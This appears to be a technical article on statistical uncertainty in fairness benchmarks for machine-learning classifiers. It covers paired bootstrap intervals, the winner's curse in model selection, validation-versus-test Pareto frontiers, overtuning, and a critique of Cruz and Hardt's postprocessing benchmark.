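The choice of method can change whether a model appears to perform differently across groups. Lum and colleagues trained an income classifier on census data and measured how much its true positive rate varied across eight age groups and across five racial groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. The ordinary bootstrap intervals for this variation excluded zero for both age and race, which suggests real differences, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero.

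The same bias may explain some lopsided intervals in *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting deepfake videos. One detector had an equalized odds gap of 31 points over eight combinations of gender and race, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 21 to 69. Another had a gap of 22 points, with an interval from 10 to 36. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the second detector is fairer, because the errors of two models tested on the same data are usually related.

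### Comparing two models on the same people

Some people are hard for almost any model to classify. A validation set that happens to contain many of them lowers every candidate's accuracy, and one with an unusual set of minority members shifts every candidate's gap. Much of this shared error cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If both scores have the same variance, their difference has a smaller variance than either score whenever the correlation between them is above 0.5.

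For accuracy, only the people whom exactly one of the models classifies correctly matter. Let b be the share whom only model A gets right and c the share whom only model B gets right. The difference in accuracy is b − c, and its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n].

Suppose that two models in the worked example are both 80% accurate, and each is right about 3% of people whom the other gets wrong. The difference then has a standard error of √(0.06 / 2,000) ≈ 0.005. Each accuracy has a standard error of 0.009, and two separate samples of 2,000 people would give the difference one of 0.013. If the models differ in the same way among the positive cases of each group, the standard error of the difference between their signed gaps is

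√(0.06 / 60 + 0.06 / 540) ≈ 0.033,

compared with 0.054 for each gap. This is a real improvement, but the 60 minority positives still limit the precision.

The advantage of pairing depends on how similar the models are. In this example, if exactly one of the two models is right for more than 16% of people, the estimate of their accuracy difference is less precise than the estimate of either accuracy. That share is probably much lower for two settings of the same algorithm. A strong fairness intervention may change enough decisions to make pairing less helpful.

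A paired bootstrap uses the shared error without requiring a formula for it:

1. Draw as many people as the data split contains, with replacement, and keep both models' predictions for each person drawn.
2. Calculate the accuracy and constraint violation of both models on this resample.
3. Subtract one model's results from the other's.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of each set of differences.

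Drawing people separately for each model would remove the correlation and make the intervals too wide. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap has the same drawback.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) computes paired intervals for changes in a demographic parity gap by resampling 1,000 test documents 10,000 times. It repeats the analysis for five random seeds and counts how many of the five intervals include zero for each of seven legal articles. A count near five means no detectable change, but the study could easily miss a moderate effect because the protected group has only 136 or 59 documents, depending on how the study identifies ethnicity.

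The resamples can also show how often one model beats the other on both accuracy and fairness, which is close to checking for dominance. Barrainkua and colleagues propose a similar comparison with a Bayesian model. They set a margin for each metric within which a difference is too small to matter, then estimate the probability that the two methods are practically equivalent and the probability that one is better on both metrics by more than these margins.

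Pairing reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias in absolute gaps, which is largest for the fairest models. A paired interval also doesn't account for selection if the two models were chosen from many candidates using the same validation data.

### Uncertainty from training and selection

So far the models have been fixed, and only the people used to evaluate them have varied. A claim about an intervention is broader, because new training data would also produce different models. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, divide the total uncertainty in a model's predictions into four terms. Let D be the data, M the selected model, θ its fitted parameters and ŷ a prediction. If variance is the measure of uncertainty, their decomposition becomes

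Var(ŷ) = E[Var(ŷ | M, θ, D)] + E[Var(E[ŷ | M, θ, D] | M, D)] + E[Var(E[ŷ | M, D] | D)] + Var(E[ŷ | D]).

- **Aleatoric uncertainty**, the first term, would remain even if we knew the right model and its parameters exactly.
- **Estimation uncertainty** comes from not knowing the parameters of a given model.
- **Selection uncertainty** comes from not knowing which model to use.
- **Data uncertainty** comes from having drawn one sample and not another.

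The same division applies to a model's measured unfairness. Panero and colleagues calculate the estimation and data terms but not the selection term, and they treat the strength of the fairness constraint as fixed. Fairness benchmarks often tune that strength, so intervals like theirs omit part of the uncertainty in a selected model.

The outer loop of their nested bootstrap resamples the whole dataset and splits the result into training and validation parts. The inner loop resamples the training part, fits a model with the required level of fairness, and measures its unfairness and accuracy on the validation part. Their linear regression simulations used 100 outer and 20 inner resamples, so they fitted 2,000 models for each simulated dataset, and they simulated 50 datasets for every combination of settings. Because resampling comes before splitting, copies of the same person can land in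 both parts. This could make the validation results look too good, although the effect is probably small for the simple regression models they use.

They tested the approach on two real datasets, with race, sex and age as the sensitive attributes. They used linear regression to predict the undergraduate grades of 20,800 US law students, and logistic regression on COMPAS, which covers 5,855 defendants. They measured unfairness as the share of the model's fit that comes from the sensitive attributes, and capped it at values from 0.01 to 0.5.

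The resampled models' unfairness levels were centred close to the limit, so some exceeded it. A developer who wanted to meet a legal threshold with high probability would have to aim below it. The levels varied more on COMPAS, where the smallest combinations of race and sex had just two people. The intervals for the model's coefficients were narrow enough on the law school data to distinguish neighbouring limits, but on COMPAS the intervals for limits of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, even though the point estimates were far apart.

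These figures can't be read as gaps in true positive rates, because they use a different measure of unfairness. But they suggest that, on a dataset the size of COMPAS, a benchmark can plot two candidates with quite different fairness settings as separate points even when there isn't enough data to distinguish them reliably.

Panero and colleagues prefer inprocessing for this kind of analysis because, they argue, postprocessing treats the trained model as a black box and so hides the uncertainty from fitting and selecting it. That is true for someone who receives a finished model, but people running a benchmark train their own models and could rerun the whole procedure, including postprocessing, on every resample. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since with 1,000 candidates per dataset, even 100 resamples would mean training 100,000 models for each dataset.

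### Fairness overfitting on training data

A model's fairness can also differ between its training data and new data. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on COMPAS, with gender as the sensitive attribute, using either ordinary training or one of three fairness penalties. For each training set size n, they drew 21 samples of 2n people and split each sample into training and test halves in 50 ways, for a total of 1,050 runs per method.

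All four methods were less fair on test data than on training data, especially when n was small. Some penalties slightly reduced this gap, while others increased it, sometimes to twice its size under ordinary training.

Laakom and colleagues measure the effect with the fairness generalization error. For demographic parity, let L(w, S) be the absolute difference between the average predictions of model w for the two groups in dataset S. (They add 2 to each group's size to avoid dividing by zero.) If W is the model trained on S, and S′ is a new dataset of the same size, then

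fairness generalization error = E[L(W, S′) − L(W, S)].

A positive value means that the model is less fair on new data. The first term is an average of measured absolute gaps, which are biased upward. In the COMPAS experiment, the test sets were as small as the training sets, so part of the apparent improvement in test fairness with larger n may be a decline in this bias.

They also prove upper limits on the error. In its simplest form, the limit for demographic parity is

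√{(n/2) × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I(W; V)},

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of training rows in the two groups. I(W; V) is the mutual information between the model and the training rows' features and group labels, and measures how much the model reveals about those rows. A model that doesn't depend on its training data has a limit of zero.

For a given n, the group-size term is smallest when the groups are equal. With 2,000 training rows, a split of 1,800 to 200 makes the limit about 2.8 times as high as an even split does, if the mutual information is the same. For equalized odds, the corresponding term depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as minority positives. The small number of people in that combination is also the main reason a measured gap is imprecise.

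An upper limit doesn't show that the actual error rises with imbalance, so Laakom and colleagues drew half of every training batch from each group. On COMPAS with 2,500 training rows, this reduced the gender gap on test data from 0.026 to 0.003 for one method and from 0.098 to 0.008 for another, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for the third. These results don't show why balancing helped, because it also changes what the model learns.

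This research concerns the gap between training and test data, not the gap between validation and test data. If a model overfits its fairness penalty to the training rows, the problem should also appear on validation data, because training uses neither the validation rows nor the test rows. This overfitting therefore doesn't explain why a model on the validation frontier would miss the test frontier.

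## Why can a model chosen on the validation frontier be off the test frontier?

Validation and test scores both contain sampling error, so a candidate can look better than it is on either split. Candidates that look too good on validation data are more likely to be selected, but the test frontier tends to include those that look too good on test data. Sometimes the two splits also represent different populations. The following example uses invented figures for five candidates, with averages that weight accuracy and fairness (one minus the violation) equally.

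| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation violation | Validation average | Test accuracy | Test violation | Test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.820 | 0.20 | 0.8100 | 0.814 | 0.19 | 0.8120 |
| M2 | 0.815 | 0.12 | 0.8475 | 0.816 | 0.13 | 0.8430 |
| M3 | 0.805 | 0.06 | 0.8725 | 0.803 | 0.10 | 0.8515 |
| M4 | 0.812 | 0.14 | 0.8360 | 0.811 | 0.12 | 0.8455 |
| M5 | 0.800 | 0.08 | 0.8600 | 0.804 | 0.07 | 0.8670 |

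On validation data, M2 dominates M4 and M3 dominates M5, so the frontier consists of M1, M2 and M3. The highest-accuracy rule selects M1, and the equal-weight average selects M3. On test data, M2 dominates M1 and M5 dominates M3, so the frontier consists of M2, M4 and M5. Neither selected model is on the test frontier, but M4 is, although it was dominated on validation data.

M1 was much less fair than M2 on both splits, and only its higher accuracy kept it on the validation frontier. Its accuracy was 0.005 higher than M2's on validation data but 0.002 lower on test data, so it was not on the test frontier. M3 was fairer and more accurate than M5 on validation data, but less fair and less accurate on test data.

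Sampling error commonly produces changes of this size. In the earlier example of 2,000 people with 60 minority positives, the difference between two similar models had a standard error of about 0.005 for accuracy and 0.033 for the gap in true positive rates. A change between splits includes the sampling error of both, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, or about 0.008 and 0.047. For comparison, M1's accuracy lead over M2 changed by 0.007, and M3's leads over M5 changed by 0.006 on accuracy and 0.05 on violation.

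### Close candidates swap order

Suppose that one candidate is truly better than another by δ on some metric. On each split, both scores have errors with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have correlation ρ. If the errors are normal, the measured difference has mean δ and standard deviation σ√[2(1 − ρ)]. The split therefore puts the two candidates in the wrong order with probability

q = Φ(−δ / (σ√[2(1 − ρ)])),

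where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Validation and test results disagree about the order when exactly one of them is wrong. If the splits are independent and equally large, this has probability 2q(1 − q), which is one half when the candidates are equally good.

In the earlier example, σ is about 0.009 for accuracy and ρ is about 0.81. The table gives the resulting probabilities for that split size and for a split four times as large.

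| True difference in accuracy | Wrong order, 2,000 people | Splits disagree, 2,000 people each | Wrong order, 8,000 people | Splits disagree, 8,000 people each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 36% | 46% | 23% | 36% |
| 0.005 | 18% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Models are harder to rank by fairness than by accuracy. If two models' true fairness gaps differ by 0.02, a split of 2,000 people ranks them in the wrong order 27% of the time, and validation and test splits of that size disagree on the order 40% of the time. These figures assume that the true gaps are large enough for the estimated gaps to have the same signs.

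Because the two models in the example make many of the same mistakes, a single split of 2,000 people ranks them in the wrong order in 18% of cases when their true accuracies differ by 0.005. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would rise to 35%. The two models are both right or both wrong on 94% of people, compared with 68% for two models that are each 80% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) uses the agreement expected from unrelated mistakes as its baseline for judging the similarity of 2,145 pairs of models. It proves that researchers can evaluate more models on one test set without overfitting when the models are similar.

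*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) treats each measured accuracy as a true accuracy plus an error specific to the split. Two settings then keep their order between validation and test if, on both splits, the difference between their true accuracies is larger than the difference between their errors.

Swaps are easy to find in real experiments. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared two classifiers on 100 random partitions of a benchmark dataset. One had the lower test error on 64 partitions and the other on 36. At those rates, two independent partitions would have different winners 46% of the time. Some of this variation comes from the training data, which also differed between partitions.

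Suppose that on validation data model A is more accurate and model B is fairer, so neither dominates the other. If only their order on accuracy changes on the test data, B dominates A. If only their order on fairness changes, A dominates B. If both change, neither dominates the other, but someone who chose A for its accuracy now has the fairer and less accurate model. Feurer and colleagues illustrate this exchange as a separate problem from losing a place on the frontier, since it can also lead to unexpectedly poor performance.

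### The best validation score is partly luck

If K candidates are equally good, the highest of their scores exceeds its true value on average by

m_K × σ√(1 − ρ),

where m_K is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because an error that all candidates share gives none of them an advantage.

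For 50 candidates, the expected excess is therefore about 2.25σ√(1 − ρ). In the example, this is 0.009 for accuracy, but it would be 0.020 if the candidates' errors were uncorrelated. Searching 1,000 candidates instead of 50 would raise the excess only from 0.009 to about 0.013, because m_K grows slowly with K.

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, give an extreme case. A classifier that guesses the results of 20 fair coin flips has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 independent classifiers like this, there is an 18% chance that at least one does. That classifier's score will fall on new flips, even though nobody overfitted a model or reused test data.

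Economists call this effect the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula of the same form for the excess and cites a review of classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01.

Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy favors models that were lucky on accuracy. Choosing by an equal-weight average of accuracy and fairness selects almost entirely for luck on fairness, because the fairness gap's standard error is six times that of accuracy. If the two errors are unrelated, the gap accounts for 97% of the error variance in the average. With 50 equally good candidates, the model with the best average would look about 5 points fairer than it is, but only about 0.1 points more accurate.

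The five invented models fit this pattern. M1, selected for accuracy, lost the most accuracy on test data, and M3, selected mainly for its low violation, had the largest rise in violation. Across all five models, average accuracy fell by less than 0.001 and average violation rose by only 0.002.

Real candidates differ in quality, and this reduces the excess. Let s = σ√(1 − ρ) be the part of the error that candidates do not share, and let their true scores be normally distributed with standard deviation τ. The expected excess of the selected candidate is then

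m_K × s² / √(τ² + s²).

This is 71% of the excess for equally good candidates when τ = s, and 32% when τ = 3s. In *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, McLatchie and Vehtari (2023) likewise describe the bias as negligible when one model is much better than the rest. They use expected maxima to estimate the bias from ordinary cross-validation results, which takes far less computation than repeating the selection inside another round of cross-validation.

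### The test frontier is also partly luck

A model selected on validation data has test scores that match its population performance on average. The models on the test frontier are chosen by their test scores, so those scores tend to be better than their population performance. A model can therefore miss the test frontier even if it is on the population frontier.

Fifty equally good candidates show how strong this effect can be. None truly dominates another, so all 50 are on the population frontier. If a model's accuracy error says nothing about its fairness error, the average number on the test frontier is

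1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50 ≈ 4.5.

The validation frontier also has 4.5 members on average, and being on one frontier does not change a model's chance of being on the other. A model from the validation frontier therefore has only a 9% chance (4.5/50) of being on the test frontier, even though no better model exists.

A model that is truly more accurate than many rivals may still not have the highest test accuracy. Suppose one model is truly 0.005 more accurate than each of 49 equally good rivals. On a test set of 2,000 people, it beats any particular rival 82% of the time, but it has the highest accuracy of all 50 only about 20% of the time. It can still be on the test frontier if it is fairer than every model that has higher test accuracy.

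The same problem occurs in optimisation with noisy measurements. In an example from *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation* (2021), the measured frontier lies well beyond the true one, and some of its members are dominated when judged by their average results instead of a single lucky one. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) distinguishes the error of including a dominated alternative in the frontier from the error of leaving out a non-dominated one.

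Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes a third problem, which can occur even when the frontier has the right members. Users see only the measured values, so they may pick a model that suits them less well than another on the frontier. In his example, increasing the noise twentyfold improved the measured frontier's summary score from 12.7 to 7.1 (lower is better), but the true score of the solutions that users would have picked worsened slightly, from 13.0 to 13.4.

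Fregonara and colleagues tested model selection directly for one objective, accuracy. In each run on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, they trained 30 versions of a neural network and compared the version with the highest validation accuracy with the one with the highest test accuracy. The second could never score lower on the test set, because it was chosen for its score there. But on a separate set of 2,000 images, the difference between the two was within the variation from run to run, so much of the second model's apparent advantage was probably luck.

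### The test data may come from a different time or place

So far, both splits have been random samples from one population. Some benchmarks instead use test data from a later period. For one medical care dataset, Cruz and Hardt trained and validated models on survey panels from 2015 and early 2016, then tested them on the next panel, collected in 2016. They used 10,020 people for validation and 15,675 for testing.

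When the validation and test populations differ, the true difference between two candidates can be δ_V in the validation population and δ_T in the test population. If these have opposite signs, the candidates' true order reverses. For example, a bank's model might rely on a type of employment that predicts repayment well in one region and badly in another. Larger splits make this kind of reversal more likely to appear in the results, but they make a reversal caused by sampling error less likely.

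A change in population doesn't change which models are on the frontier if it lowers every candidate's accuracy by the same amount and doesn't affect their fairness. Fregonara and colleagues cite earlier work that built new test sets for two image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other, mostly because the new images were different, but the models kept their ranking. Fairness rankings may be less stable, since the mix of people within a small group can change without much effect on overall accuracy.

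Plotting how every candidate's scores change from validation to test can help separate selection luck from a change in population. Selection luck mainly affects the selected models, while a new population often shifts the scores of all the candidates. But a shared shift doesn't prove that the population changed, because similar models also share much of their sampling error. In a footnote to their benchmark, Feurer and colleagues attribute the selected models' lost places on the frontier to a shift in distribution "due to random sampling". This is ordinary sampling error, which larger splits would reduce.

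### Overfitting in model selection

An optimiser that keeps adjusting hyperparameters to the same validation data may also move systematically towards settings that suit the people in that data and are worse for everyone else. Cawley and Talbot call this overfitting in model selection.

They demonstrated this on artificial data with a known distribution, which let them calculate each model's true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and trained a kernel ridge regression classifier, which makes predictions from the similarity between examples. An optimiser then adjusted the classifier's hyperparameters step by step to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. The average cross-validation error kept falling, but the average true error fell for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

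Random search over normally distributed candidates wouldn't produce this rise, because the expected true score of the selected candidate, m_K × τ² / √(τ² + s²), increases with K. Trying more candidates makes the validation score more misleading but still improves the selected model on average. For true performance to get worse, later steps must lead to settings that score better on the sample but are actually worse.

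Cawley and Talbot found that more validation data improved selection. With a fixed training set of 256 examples, they selected two hyperparameters using 100 different validation sets, first with 64 examples each and then with 256. The larger sets gave settings much closer to the best ones and fewer models with high true error. They also point out that a biased score can work better for selection than an unbiased one if it varies less. Random error affects the order of the candidates, while a bias shared by all of them doesn't.

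An experiment on 13 standard datasets compared a simple version of the classifier with a more flexible one. The simple version has one hyperparameter that controls sensitivity to all the inputs, while the flexible version has a separate one for each input. Since the simple version is a special case of the flexible one, the flexible version would do at least as well if both were tuned perfectly. In practice, the flexible version had lower average selection error on 11 datasets but higher test error on 8 of those 11. On a heart disease dataset, its selection error was 37.0, against 42.6 for the simple version, but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7%.

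Evaluating on data already used for tuning hid some of this damage. When Cawley and Talbot tuned the simple version once on all the data and then cross-validated it, its estimated error was lower on all 13 datasets than when they repeated the tuning within each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was often as large as typical differences between competing algorithms.

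Schneider and colleagues studied how often such losses occur in practice. They define overtuning by following the configuration with the best validation score as a search proceeds. Let e_first be the test error of the first configuration, e_final that of the last one to take the validation lead, and e_best the lowest test error of any configuration that held the lead along the way. Overtuning is e_final − e_best, and relative overtuning is

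(e_final − e_best) / (e_first − e_best).

If the test error starts at 0.20, falls to 0.15 and ends at 0.16, overtuning is 0.01. Relative overtuning is 0.2, because a fifth of the 0.05 improvement was lost. A relative overtuning above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first.

They applied this measure to runs from seven published tuning studies, leaving out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning never improved test performance by at least 0.001. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a relative value below 0.1. The runs with a value above 1 are the 10% mentioned earlier. One study had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs. These rates may be somewhat too high, because e_best is the lowest of several errors estimated on a test set and is therefore partly low by chance.

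To find the causes, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from one of the studies, each with 500 randomly drawn configurations. The runs covered four algorithms, three performance metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation methods, with ten repetitions on each of ten binary classification problems. In their regression model, using 5,000 rows instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of any overtuning. Replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by 38%. The odds rose during a search and levelled off about three quarters of the way through. They were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as for a penalised linear model.

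Both papers study one objective at a time, and neither measures fairness. With two objectives, a model can fall off the frontier if its ranking against a rival changes on either metric between validation and test. Group gaps are also much noisier than accuracy. The papers' overtuning rates therefore don't carry over to fairness benchmarks, though sample size and search length probably have similar effects there.

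### How much a miss matters

With 50 equally good candidates, every rule that uses only validation results has the same 9% chance of picking a model on the test frontier, so a miss isn't evidence of a bad selection rule or a mistake in the experiment. Only selecting on the test data would guarantee a model on that frontier, and it would make the reported results too optimistic.

A procedure with fewer misses does not necessarily produce better models. Schneider and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one search tries a single configuration and gets a test error of 0.35. Another search tries ten and ends with a test error of 0.22, although the configuration with the best validation score earlier in the search had a test error of 0.20. The second search produces the better model even though it is the only one with overtuning.

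How far a selected model is from the test frontier is more informative than whether it is off the frontier. On test data, M1 is 0.002 less accurate and 0.06 less fair than M2, but someone who selected for accuracy alone had already accepted a fairness difference of 0.08 on validation data. M3 is 0.001 less accurate and 0.03 less fair than M5, so its equal-weight average of accuracy and fairness is 0.0155 lower. For splits like those in the earlier example, both accuracy deficits and M3's fairness deficit are smaller than one standard error. Averaging the validation and test results puts M1 and M3 back on the frontier, but this average still favours them because they were selected using their validation scores.

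Even the distance exaggerates the true loss, because the models on the test frontier are partly lucky. With 50 equally good candidates, the selected model is on average 0.009 less accurate than the best one on a test set of 2,000 people, but nothing has been lost. When the candidates' true scores vary, the expected true loss from selecting on noisy results is

m_K × τ × [1 − τ / √(τ² + s²)].

This loss is zero when the candidates are equally good, because any choice will do, and small when they are very different, because the best one is easy to identify. In between, it is at most about 0.30 × m_K × s. In the example, that maximum is 0.0026 for accuracy, or about a quarter of a percentage point, and about 0.016 for the gap, so a mistaken choice can reduce fairness more than accuracy.

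The gap is often modest for a single objective as well. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models, using eight network designs on each of five image and language benchmarks. They measured how far the test accuracy of the model with the best validation accuracy fell below the best test accuracy among the same 30 candidates. The average shortfall ranged from 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, it was smaller than the standard deviation of the selected model's test accuracy across runs. The largest shortfall was on the smallest of the three language datasets, which had 2,767 examples in total.

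Larger splits reduce the distance. Using four times as many people halves s and the maximum expected loss. When the candidates differ by much more than the noise, the loss shrinks even faster, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of people. Both splits need to be large because a large validation set improves the choice of model and a large test set makes the frontier used to judge that choice less noisy.

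Adding candidates makes misses much more common but less serious. Suppose five models are evenly spaced along a frontier whose accuracies span 0.05. Neighbours differ by 0.0125, and a split of 2,000 people puts a given pair of neighbours in the wrong order on accuracy about 1% of the time. With 50 models over the same range, neighbours differ by only 0.001 and the figure rises to 43%, but the models that change places are nearly the same, so each swap makes little difference. A larger search may also find better models, which a count of misses doesn't show.

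Feurer and colleagues tuned random forests for precision and recall on German credit data, with 200 people in each of the validation and test sets. Increasing the search from 50 to 500 candidates raised the hypervolume of the validation frontier from 0.57 to 0.66. The difference between the most and least favourable ways of scoring the returned set on test data fell from 0.018 at 50 candidates to 0.016 at 100, then rose to 0.021 at 200 and 0.066 at 500. These figures come from one dataset and one split, so they can't establish how the difference usually changes with the number of candidates.

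## What did the benchmark of 11,000 models that reported the effect find?

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models and found no method that beat postprocessing the most accurate model available. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proposed postprocessing in 2016 as a way to achieve equalized odds, and hundreds of later papers presented methods that were supposed to do better. Cruz and Hardt designed their benchmark to test whether those methods did, so they mention the effect only in the caption of an appendix figure.

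### Why earlier comparisons were unfair to postprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies made two mistakes. The first was to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually applied postprocessing to make error rates exactly equal, while most other methods leave a gap, and closing the last of that gap can lower accuracy substantially. In an example from Cruz and Hardt's 2024 conference presentation, a model is 80.1% accurate with no constraint, 79.9% accurate with a violation of 0.05, and 77.6% accurate with exact equality. With relaxed postprocessing, this model dominates a rival with 79% accuracy and a violation of 0.05, but researchers who tested only exact postprocessing would miss this.

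The second mistake was comparing methods built on different base models. For example, an inprocessing method based on gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, may beat a postprocessed logistic regression only because gradient boosting predicts better.

### Unprocessing

To put methods on an equal footing, Cruz and Hardt write π_r(f) for the classifier that results from taking model f's scores and choosing a threshold for each group so as to

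minimise the loss, subject to constraint violation ≤ r.

Exact postprocessing is π₀(f). Unprocessing is π_∞(f), which puts no limit on the violation and so recovers the best unconstrained classifier that can be built from the scores.

Suppose model A, trained without a fairness intervention, has an accuracy of 0.82 and a violation of 0.35, while model B, trained with a fairness penalty, has an accuracy of 0.80 and a violation of 0.05. Neither dominates the other. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 0.81, we can compare the unprocessed B with A directly, and A has the better scores. We can also postprocess A to a violation of 0.05 and compare the result with the original B.

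Unprocessing should barely change a model trained without a fairness intervention. Such training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within each group, so in each group, a share p of the people with score p have a positive outcome. Accepting one of these people is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability p. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5 in every group, which is the usual default.

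On the income data, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed models from the two best inprocessing methods. These models moved into the region of high accuracy and high fairness violation that only models trained without a fairness intervention had occupied before, and the two groups of models then overlapped. This suggests that the interventions had mostly changed the decision threshold for each group and had little effect on the quality of the underlying scores.

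### Relaxed postprocessing

Postprocessing to a chosen level of fairness violation takes more work than exact postprocessing. Popular software packages didn't offer it, so Cruz and Hardt wrote their own package, error-parity.

The method starts from each group's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. A single threshold gives a point on the curve. Choosing at random between two thresholds gives a point on the straight line between them, so a group can reach any point in the convex hull of its curve. Let γ₀(s) and γ₁(s) be the false and true positive rates chosen for group s. The overall rates γ₀ and γ₁ are averages over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the people with that outcome. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the population with negative and positive outcomes, the problem is to

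minimise p₀γ₀ + p₁(1 − γ₁),

subject to |γ₀(s) − γ₀(t)| ≤ r and |γ₁(s) − γ₁(t)| ≤ r for every pair of groups s and t,

with each group's point inside its own hull. The quantity being minimised is the error rate. (Cruz and Hardt's version also allows the two kinds of mistake to have different costs.) Because the objective and all the constraints are linear, standard linear programming software can usually solve the problem in a few seconds.

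With r = 0, all groups must share a single point, which must lie inside every hull. For groups whose scores predict better, some decisions may then have to be made at random, which lowers accuracy. A small positive r lets each group stay nearer to its own best point. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, an r of 0.05 was enough to remove the need for randomisation.

### The experiment

The four standard algorithms were gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Cruz and Hardt paired all four with two preprocessing methods (a correlation remover and learned fair representations) and with exponentiated gradient, an inprocessing method. They paired three of the four with grid search, another inprocessing method. The 20th algorithm was FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints.

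Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 evaluation scenarios. Five scenarios were census tasks with four racial groups, and five were the same tasks with only the two largest groups, White and Black. The eleventh used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US survey of healthcare use. The procedure had five steps:

1. Train the 1,000 models on the training set.
2. Unprocess every model on the validation set and measure its accuracy there.
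3. Choose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy. The original model is m′ and its unprocessed version is m*.
4. Postprocess m′ on the validation set with r = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, up to the violation of m*.
5. Measure accuracy and violation on the test set for all 1,000 original models and for every postprocessed version of m′.

Fairness plays no part in the choice of m′. The table shows which algorithm produced it on the census tasks with four groups.

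| Task | Rows | Algorithm behind m* | Accuracy of m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting | 0.821 |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting | 0.808 |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 0.713 |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with grid search | 0.770 |
| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting with correlation remover | 0.831 |

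In all 11 scenarios, the postprocessed versions of this one model dominated or matched every other model on test data. Cruz and Hardt count another model as matched if it falls within the 95% bootstrap interval around the postprocessing curve.

On three of the five tasks, m′ came from a fairness intervention. Cruz and Hardt reason that the intervention must have found more accurate scores, since unprocessing removes its other effects. But it may have come first by chance. Six of the 20 cohorts used gradient boosting. If all of these were equally good except the weak one with learned fair representations, gradient boosting without an intervention would come first one time in five. It came first on two of the five tasks, so the table is not evidence that interventions improve the scores. The lead on the employment task was probably small, because two figure captions for that task list different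 interventions for m*, the correlation remover and grid search, with the same accuracy of 0.831.

The two-group versions reuse the census data, so the 11 scenarios are not independent tests. Some also leave little violation for an intervention to reduce. On the income task, the violation of m* falls from 0.38 with four groups to 0.16 with two, and on the two-group employment and address tasks it is below 0.01 before any postprocessing. Cruz and Hardt advise against using those two as fairness benchmarks.

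### Models A and B

The figures that involve the selection effect illustrate unprocessing on the income task. Each shows models A and B, which the highest-accuracy and weighted-sum rules picked in their cohorts. The plot legends list two cohorts, although the caption could suggest that A and B come from the same one. The appendix figure has four pairs. One compares a gradient boosting model with a gradient boosting model trained by exponentiated gradient, and another compares a random forest with a neural network trained on data from the correlation remover.

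For each pair, one panel shows the original models on test data, another shows them after unprocessing, and a third adds their postprocessing curves. Neither original model dominates the other. After unprocessing, model A is more accurate than model B, and its postprocessing curve is better at every level of fairness violation. Cruz and Hardt conclude that whichever of two models is more accurate after unprocessing is also more accurate under any fairness limit.

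The figures are weaker evidence about the interventions themselves, because A is the most accurate of 50 models, while B was selected partly for its fairness. We would therefore expect A to be more accurate even if both cohorts were equally good. To compare the cohorts, one would choose the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy from each.

The main figure's caption describes A and B as Pareto-efficient but omits the appendix caption's warning that some models may be off their cohort's frontier. Cruz and Hardt don't say how many models missed the frontier or by how much. There would be 440 models to check, two for each of the 20 cohorts in each of 11 scenarios.

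Cruz and Hardt released result files with accuracy and fairness metrics and bootstrap percentiles for every trained model, but they don't specify which splits the files cover. If the files include both validation and test results, anyone can count the selected models that miss the test Pareto frontier without training a model, by computing both frontiers for each cohort and looking up the selected models. Without the validation results, someone would have to repeat the experiment, which took 20,526 processor hours.

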